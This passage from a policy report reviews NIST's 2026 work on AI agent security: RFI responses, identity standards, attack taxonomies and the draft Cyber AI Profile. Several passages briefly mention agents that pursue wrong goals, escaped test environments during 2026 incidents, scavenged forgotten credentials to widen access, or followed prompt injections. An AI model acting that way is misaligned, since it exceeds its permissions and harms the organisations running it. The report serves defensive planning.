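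NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) asked about agents separately, in a request for information on 8 January 2026. It asked about agents that make lasting changes outside themselves, and about risks that come from the model rather than from ordinary software bugs. NIST described three such risks: an attacker may feed the model hostile data, someone may have planted a backdoor in it, or the model may pursue the wrong goal even though nobody has tampered with it. The break-ins during security tests in the summer of 2026 are examples of the third.

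The questions covered threats, security practices, ways to assess an agent, limits on its environment, and what government and researchers should do next. CAISI picked out nine for respondents with little time. These included how well organisations can undo an agent's unwanted actions, and which existing cybersecurity guidelines suit agents and where they fall short.

Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews the responses. The most common position was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of creating a new one. Amazon, Microsoft and several industry groups were among those who wanted overlays or profiles for agents. This isn't surprising from large companies, which have already invested in the existing frameworks, but it also suits a small company that would rather not learn a new one. The delay to COSAiS is more awkward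 because it is supposed to supply these overlays.

Other respondents focused on particular threats. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for logging in, thought the most pressing one was that people routinely share their own credentials with agents, as the booking company did when it set up its agent under an engineer's account. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, was more worried about hostile instructions in emails and documents. Its *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) compares them to "reflexive control", a Cold War tactic of tricking opponents into acting against their own interests.

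NIST published its summary of the responses in May 2026 as report AI 800-5. Riggs and colleagues found that security concerns were holding back the adoption of agents. Respondents wanted the government to offer implementation guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. The summary is useful evidence of respondents' views, but it contains no controls for a company to apply.

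Responses to the request are easy to confuse with comments on the Cyber AI Profile, because both consultations were open from 8 to 30 January. The responses are on regulations.gov under docket number NIST-2025-0035, while comments on the profile were emailed to the profile's team.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026, CAISI launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative to help agents work securely and work with one another. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates voluntary standards in the US, describes the initiative's three parts in *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026): support for industry-developed standards, support for open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

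CAISI also announced online listening sessions on what stops organisations from adopting AI, including in finance. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions to take part early, because the resulting standards could influence procurement requirements and supervisors' decisions.

The initiative is a programme of work, so the booking company can't adopt it or claim to comply with it. Its value will depend on the documents it produces. In October 2026, CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), published a guide to incidents in training and testing. The guide links its practices to CSF outcomes, so a company could place them in its existing profile.

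### How an agent proves who it is

NIST's work on agent identity is closer to something a company can use. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The NCCoE took comments from 5 February to 2 April and noted that its questions were distinct from CAISI's.

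They asked how to identify an agent, how it should prove its identity, and how to record its actions so that nobody can later deny authorising them. They also asked how an organisation can apply least privilege, which means giving an agent only the permissions it needs, when it can't fully predict what the agent will need to do. The booking company avoided this difficulty by giving its agent a short list of permitted changes. An agent with a more open-ended job, such as research, would be harder to restrict in advance.

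The paper and a later blog post, NIST's *Back to the Future*, mention several standards that could put the company's earlier decisions into practice.

| What the company needs | Standard | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that a request comes from the agent's control program | SPIFFE | Gives a running program a cryptographic identity |
| Access to one server for 15 minutes | OAuth 2.0 with Rich Authorization Requests | Issues a temporary token for a specific action instead of broad access |
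| Protection if someone copies a token | DPoP | Makes whoever presents the token prove that they hold a matching secret key |
| The verified name of the employee making a request | OpenID Connect | Passes on the identity of someone who has logged in |
| Removal of the agent's accounts when it retires | SCIM | Creates, updates and removes identities across several systems |

A small company would normally get these through its cloud provider or login service rather than build them. It can ask each supplier which ones the supplier's products support.

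An old administrator key turned up in the company's drill. Anyone who finds an ordinary key like this can use it, because the key doesn't prove who is presenting it. NIST warns that agents given a broad instruction may themselves find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. Short-lived tokens help only if the company also finds and cancels the old keys.

NIST also describes a danger in the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. The protocol's elicitation feature asks the user for more information during a task. This helps when the agent needs to know which of two servers to restart, but someone could misuse it to ask for a password. The protocol's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. The booking company could go further and tell its staff that the agent will never ask for a password.

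Some commenters on the post thought identity standards don't address the harder problem. One pointed out that an agent may receive permission for a task and then switch tools, or hand work to another agent, until nobody knows whether it still has its original authority. Another argued that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does there. Both are right about the standards' limits. A hijacked agent with a valid token could still shrink the wrong server, which is why the company also has an hourly cap and a monitor. But an agent with its own identity is much easier to investigate and stop.

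*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper received more than 600 formal responses. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now links to a summary of the responses and an online collection of resources, and NIST accepts further comments at any time. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the blog series on 27 October.

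The main product will be a practice guide with working examples that the NCCoE builds in its laboratory from commercial technology. Booth and colleagues proposed three settings for the examples: office work, security, and developing and installing software. The last is closest to the booking company's agent. The first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it won't help the company decide how to treat a customer's shopping agent that tries to make a booking.

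### The new taxonomy of attacks

On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of SP 2400-102, a new edition of its taxonomy of attacks on AI. A taxonomy defines each kind of attack, so that a company and the testers it hires can agree on what a test covered. The draft Cyber AI Profile cites the previous edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks mainly by whether the target is predictive or generative AI.

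The new draft, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), still classifies attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The main change is the emphasis on agents. NIST's announcement (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them, and the draft adds a separate index for those attacks.

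The booking company could use that index to check its threat record (ID.RA-03) for gaps. It could also borrow definitions from the taxonomy's glossary, since the Cyber AI Profile's own is still empty. The taxonomy does not show how likely each attack is or how much it would harm the company.

The new edition may also affect the overlays. Each example in the COSAiS outline lists the 2025 edition's codes for related attacks, and NIST chooses controls partly by matching them to those attacks. An agent overlay based on the older list would start from a weaker account of attacks on agents. Until NIST finishes the new edition, anyone who uses the codes in a contract or test report should state the edition. The draft is open for comment until 18 December 2026.

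### OWASP and MITRE ATLAS

The draft Cyber AI Profile also cites two sources from outside NIST. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes short lists of the most serious risks, with examples and advice on prevention. It has one list for applications built on language models and a newer one for agents. The list for language model applications includes excessive agency, the main weakness of the booking company's original setup.

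MITRE's ATLAS is much more detailed than NIST's taxonomy. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal, such as getting into a system or stealing data, and includes countermeasures and case studies. It is also more useful for planning a realistic test because it helps a tester work out the sequence of steps in an attack.

Each source gives a different way to classify the command in the name field. OWASP's list for language models treats it as a combination of two risks, prompt injection and excessive agency, which suggests cutting permissions. ATLAS treats indirect prompt injection as one technique in a longer attack, so a tester would also ask what the attacker does next. NIST's taxonomy provides a precise definition that the company can put in its contract with that tester.

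A small team should probably start with the OWASP lists, because it can discuss one list in an afternoon. It can use ATLAS when it plans its next drill. Going through all three from the beginning would mostly repeat the same threats under different names.

### Which document to use

| Question | Document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which outcomes should we aim for? | Cyber AI Profile, IR 8596 | Preliminary draft from December 2025 |
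| Which control achieves an outcome? | SP 800-53 | Final |
| How do we check that a control works? | SP 800-53A | Final |
| How do we adapt controls to an agent? | COSAiS agent overlays, IR 8605D | Not published; the January 2026 outline has one useful entry, AC-6 |
| How should our agent log in and get access? | NCCoE concept paper and online resources | Early work; no practice guide yet |
| What do we call an attack on an agent? | SP 2400-102 | Draft, open for comment until 18 December 2026; the 2025 edition is final |
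| Which risks should we discuss first? | OWASP lists | Published |
| How might an attacker combine techniques? | MITRE ATLAS | Published |
| What do companies and researchers think about agent security? | Summary of responses, AI 800-5 | Published in May 2026; not guidance |
| How do we prepare for incidents when training or testing agents? | Guide from NIST, the NSA and CISA | Published in October 2026; voluntary |

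## What commenters asked for, where the draft stands and its legal weight

The Cyber AI Profile will probably change before the booking company finishes its first plan. NIST received more than 1,400 comments on the preliminary draft, from the January 2026 workshop and the consultation that closed the same month. One letter can contain dozens of comments, so the figure doesn't show how many organisations took part.

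Industry groups broadly agree that NIST should write the profile. BSA (2026), a software trade association, sees value in guidance based on the CSF, and workshop participants told NIST that the profile fills a gap. Commenters disagree about how detailed it should be, whom each entry is for and how much it should cover agents.

### Changes that commenters wanted

*Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2026) lists the main themes of the January workshop, including governance, the profile's stability over time, consistent vocabulary and risk-based guidance.

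The Center for Cybersecurity Policy reports that one of its groups, the Cybersecurity Coalition, asked NIST to explain the goals and strategy behind the individual controls in the Govern table, so that organisations can adapt as AI changes. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Tech group seeks additional context addressing AI risks* (2026), members of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), another trade body, find it hard to apply several overlapping frameworks at once. They want NIST to show how one set of governance arrangements could satisfy them all. The booking company has a smaller version of this problem, since it could end up consulting ten documents to secure one agent.

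Workshop participants also asked NIST to leave out very specific guidelines, because these would soon date. But they wanted more examples involving agents, and resources detailed enough for small organisations to follow. NIST can't fully satisfy both requests in one document. It could keep lasting advice in the profile, such as "be able to remove an agent's access quickly", and put details such as credential lifetimes in a separate guide that is easier to revise.

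Participants expected the profile to give different industries a common vocabulary, although its glossary is still empty. The Hacking Policy Council, also part of the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, wants NIST to separate security risks from broader concerns such as bias and hallucination, because organisations find, fix and disclose them in different ways. The distinction helps organisations decide whom to tell about a problem, but it is less useful for planning for outages, because an agent that hallucinates a server number can shut down the wrong machine without an attack.

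Some commenters asked for use cases on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and assembly lines. ITI wanted advice on AI that monitors or controls critical infrastructure, including how it should fail safely. Others asked for annotated case studies of real attacks on an AI supply chain. NIST considers those outside the profile's scope but useful for future planning.

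Risk-based guidance would matter a lot for agents because the draft gives each outcome one rating per Focus Area, whether the AI suggests films or changes live servers. For the next version, NIST proposes classifying agents by their use, potential impact and level of access. That would put the booking company's operations agent in a different class from an assistant that drafts replies for staff to edit.

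### Comments about agents

Workshop participants thought agents might need special treatment in all three Focus Areas. The Cybersecurity Coalition asked NIST to define agents more clearly and discuss their risks under each of the six Functions. It also found that the draft had too little on agents that interact with other agents without human involvement, and on how to tell human and AI identities apart.

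ITI had more specific requests. It wanted organisations to track who delegated which task to an agent, and to watch for agents that act unusually fast. It also suggested replacing sensitive data with stand-in codes before it passes through an agent's workflow, much as the booking company's control program replaces customers' names.

ITI also wanted the Secure Focus Area to name the software around a model, such as agent controllers, memory stores and the programs that enforce rules. This suggestion is one of the most useful, because most of the booking company's limits depend on its control program. An attacker who altered that program could remove the hourly cap and the approval step without touching the model. A company that listed only its models would leave out the control program, which most needs protecting.

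Commenters disagree about how far people can supervise AI systems. Workshop participants saw human checks as essential for now. ITI argued that checking by hand is very difficult, perhaps impossible, in organisations that run many AI systems, and that AI will have to help with continuous checks. Both positions can be right if people approve the few dangerous actions and software monitors the rest, but neither the participants nor ITI proposed which actions should need a person's approval.

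The Hacking Policy Council recommended rewards for outsiders who report flaws, as well as AI red teaming, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. Many of its members do such testing, so they stand to benefit from more of it. The advice is still sound for agents, since purpose-built attacks have succeeded far more often than known attacks.

### Rasmussen's case for a shorter profile

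The management consultant Gideon Rasmussen argued in *Feedback* (2026), an email to NIST of 4 January, that the profile is too long for companies to adopt easily. He counted 151 occurrences of "Standard cybersecurity practices apply" among 428 entries, a total that assumes four columns for each of 107 Subcategories. The draft has 106 Subcategories and therefore 424 entries, but the phrase appears in roughly a third of them with either total.

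In an email, Rasmussen asked NIST to label each entry for "AI Consumer" or "AI Developer", because a company that only buys AI can ignore much of the advice on building it. Rasmussen also proposed merging the four columns into one guidance field and adding the CSF's own implementation examples, so that a company could copy each entry straight into its list of controls. For example, an entry on configuration would pair the usual advice on secure settings with an AI example about stopping suppliers from training on company data.

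NIST has not answered the email point by point in public, but its papers for the spring working sessions deal with the same issues.

| Rasmussen's proposal | NIST's position in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Label entries for AI consumers and developers | Prefers to name four roles: developers, deployers, governance and end users. Warns that assigning roles to every row could add complexity and make the profile seem rigid |
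| Merge the four columns | Reports that readers like the present structure. Plans a workbook with a combined sheet and one for each Focus Area |
| Keep only the entries that AI makes necessary | Wants a phrase in every cell, because blanks could confuse readers and ordinary security still matters for AI |
| Revise the profile every two years | Prefers to remove the ratings, partly because they would date the profile |

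The booking company shows why two labels are too few. It is a consumer because it rents its model, but it also wrote the control program and the instructions and chose the tools. If it read only the consumer entries, it could miss advice on testing the agent it built. NIST's "deployer" role fits better because it covers putting a system into use and checking that it works with older systems.

Merging the columns would put the advice on agents that is now under Defend in front of every reader, a benefit Rasmussen didn't mention. But an organisation with no AI of its own would then have to pick out the advice on AI-assisted attacks from everything else.

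Rasmussen's own list is short enough for someone at a small company to read in ten minutes. It has 27 entries in 23 Subcategories, and eight of them are about agents. Those eight cover human approval of certain tasks, role-based access, logging, limits on tools, testing and monitoring.

The list's brevity also leaves gaps. It has no entries from Respond or Recover, though it recommends incident playbooks under Identify. No entry recommends that a company give an agent its own identity, limit its network access or cut off a hijacked agent. One entry recommends running generative AI internally and blocking commercial AI services from company systems, which would disconnect the booking company's agent from its rented model. Rasmussen calls the selection subjective, and a company that used the list would still need to add and remove entries.

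### Dropping the priority ratings

NIST held three online working sessions in the spring, each with room for 500 people, and published its preferred changes in advance. The next draft may differ from these proposals.

The session on 28 April dealt with the ratings and the standard-practices phrase. NIST gave several reasons for wanting to remove the ratings. A bank might find an outcome rated 1 in the Cyber AI Profile and 3 in a finance-sector profile, and two banks might resolve the conflict differently. A low rating could also make it harder for a security team to get funding for an outcome that is critical to its organisation. NIST has published other technology profiles without ratings, including one for satellite networks.

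Commenters had found the ratings unclear, but the requests that NIST summarised were for better terms, clearer definitions, an explanation of the method or a fourth level, not for removing the ratings. Without them, a team would have to work out its priorities from the notes and references in more than 400 cells. A large bank can do that, but small organisations, which workshop participants described as already overwhelmed, would lose the quickest way to see where to start in the tables. NIST could reduce the harm by publishing a few sample plans for typical organisations, including one that runs a single agent.

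NIST also wants to reword the standard-practices phrase, and considered two new definitions. Under its preferred definition, an organisation's existing security activities are sufficient for AI systems, within the risk the organisation accepts. The rejected definition included a reminder to make sure that safeguards cover AI components, their connections and the actions they can take. That reminder would have been useful to the booking company, whose quarterly access review missed the agent.

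### Adding agents to selected rows

The discussion on 5 May covered agents and zero trust. NIST offered three ways to add material on agents: a separate section, extra text throughout the tables, or additions only to the rows where agents make the most difference. It prefers the last because it thinks a separate section would be harder to connect to the outcomes, and that adding agents everywhere would give them too much weight in a profile meant for all kinds of AI.

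In a mock-up of the second option that NIST showed at the session, every column in the row on identities and credentials (PR.AA-01) gained at least one extra paragraph about agents. Doing this across 106 rows would make the tables much longer, often without adding much new information.

NIST's suggestions for the selected rows go well beyond the December draft. Besides the advice on protecting agents that the booking company used in setting its limits, they include the following.

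| Function | Suggested additions on agents |
|---|---|
| Govern | Set how much autonomy each agent may have, which tools it may use and which actions need approval |
| Identify | List the tools and outside services an agent can reach; define the boundaries between development, test and live systems |
| Detect | Link each action to the request and approval behind it, in records that are hard to alter; look for unusual sequences of actions |
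| Respond | Write playbooks for prompt injection, stolen credentials and unintended actions; provide closely monitored emergency access |
| Recover | Have a way to stop the agent and undo its changes; confirm that repairs worked before restoring its access |

The Recover suggestions would fill the largest gap, because the December table for that Function doesn't mention agents. The boundary between test and live systems also proved important when a mistake in it let models reach real companies during the summer's test incidents at Anthropic.

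Adding text to selected rows is reasonable for a company with many kinds of AI. A company that cares only about its agents would still have to search every table for the entries that apply to them. A column marking those entries in the planned workbook would solve this, but none of the five layouts NIST described has one.

Zero trust means that no user, device, model or agent is trusted by default, so a system checks each request, even one from inside the company's network. Commenters wanted more coverage of zero trust, especially of access that lasts only as long as a task. NIST again prefers to add it to selected rows, and already has a separate guide to implementing it.

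### Roles, supply chains and a spreadsheet

The 12 May session covered roles, supply chains and file formats. NIST preferred a separate section on the AI supply chain, though a week earlier it had argued that a separate section on agents would be hard to use. The two choices are difficult to reconcile, because agents seem to need a single place to start at least as much as supply chains do. Supply chains have ten rows of their own in the Govern table, while advice on agents is spread over five of the six tables.

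Some commenters thought AI bills of materials were necessary for audits, while others thought NIST shouldn't mention them because the standards and tools were too immature. NIST is leaning towards defining an AI bill of materials as a supplement to an ordinary software bill of materials, with its minimum contents listed in an appendix. NIST's suggested list includes the model's version, its training data, the system prompts, the vector database settings and test results. The list has no separate item for an agent's tools and permissions, so the booking company would still need its inventory entry.

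NIST also proposed to publish an Excel workbook with the profile. Readers could filter the workbook by Function or Focus Area and export it to other formats. NIST's mock-ups also show sorting by priority, but that won't be possible if NIST removes the ratings. The workbook is due only with the final version, so until then a company has to copy the rows it needs from the PDF.

### Where the draft stands

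NIST accepted written comments on these proposals until 15 May. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026) lists the remaining steps: an initial public draft, a third public workshop, possibly a second public draft, and then the final version.

NIST had planned to release the initial public draft in 2026, but in mid-November its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" and linked only to the December 2025 draft. The page has used "SI" instead of "AI" since the terms changed in the autumn, while the draft keeps its old title.

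By then 21 months had passed since the concept paper. At that pace, NIST would have to start each new edition almost as soon as it finished the last to keep to the two-year revision cycle that Rasmussen proposed. The final version is unlikely before 2027, since a workshop and at least one more round of comments have to come first. The booking company shouldn't wait for it, because although the profile's wording may change and its ratings may be removed, the agent will still need its own account, a named owner and a way to switch it off.

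### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. It gives NIST no task related to the Cyber AI Profile and sets no deadline for finishing it.

The order gives NIST only a consulting role. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified way to measure the hacking abilities of AI models, and a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government early access to the most capable ones. The officials they must consult include the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence for new models.

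Other parts could affect the booking company more directly. The order calls for a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. If that works, suppliers may release urgent updates more often, and a company that installs them monthly will fall further behind. The order also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI, including agents, to break into computers. It creates no rights enforceable in court, so a customer whose data leaked couldn't sue the company under it.

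### Whether a court or regulator could use the draft

No organisation has to follow the Cyber AI Profile unless it agrees to, for instance in a contract. But if customers sue after a breach, the court may have to decide whether the company took reasonable care, and both sides can cite published voluntary guidance as evidence of what careful companies do.

Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026), a law firm's client alert from January, describes the profile as a potential benchmark for regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs. This is a prediction, and the alert cites no case in which anyone has used the draft this way. Law firms also have a commercial reason to warn clients early. But the prediction is plausible because the CSF is already widely used.

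The profile is most likely to become binding through government contracts. Congress has told the Pentagon to create a security assessment framework for the AI it buys. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the Pentagon to consider NIST's AI guidance, including the profile, because the Pentagon has often required compliance with NIST's standards. Companies that sell software to the Pentagon therefore have more reason to follow the profile's progress than those that sell only to private businesses.

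Some state laws reward companies for following NIST's frameworks. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company a defence against certain lawsuits over data breaches if its written security programme reasonably conforms to the current version of a framework on the law's list, which includes the CSF. When a final revision of a listed framework comes out, the company has a year to conform to it. The Cyber AI Profile isn't on the list, and a preliminary draft isn't a final revision, so following the draft alone would probably not earn the defence. Work done using the draft could still count towards conforming to the CSF.

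A Texas law passed in 2025 protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review. To qualify, the company must substantially comply with the generative AI profile of NIST's separate AI risk framework, or with another recognised framework for AI risk. The law mainly concerns prohibited uses of AI, such as intentional discrimination, so it would be little help after an ordinary data breach. The Cyber AI Profile would also be a weak candidate for a "recognised" framework while it is a draft that NIST expects to change. States amend such laws, so a company hoping to rely on one needs a lawyer to check the current text.

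The ratings could also matter in court. A plaintiff could ask why a company ignored an outcome that NIST rated 1, and a company could defend a gap by pointing out that NIST rated the outcome 3. Neither argument should carry much weight, because the draft allows organisations to change the ratings and treats every outcome as worth considering. If NIST removes the ratings, attention will shift to the company's own priorities and its reasons for them.

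Those records can also hurt a company. If the booking company wrote in March that its agent could delete backups, and the agent deleted them in September, the customers' lawyer would ask what happened in between. Leaving the gap out of the record would be worse, because the company could not show that it had looked for the danger. It is safer to give each serious gap a deadline and an owner, and to record any delay, the reason for it and the temporary limits on the agent.
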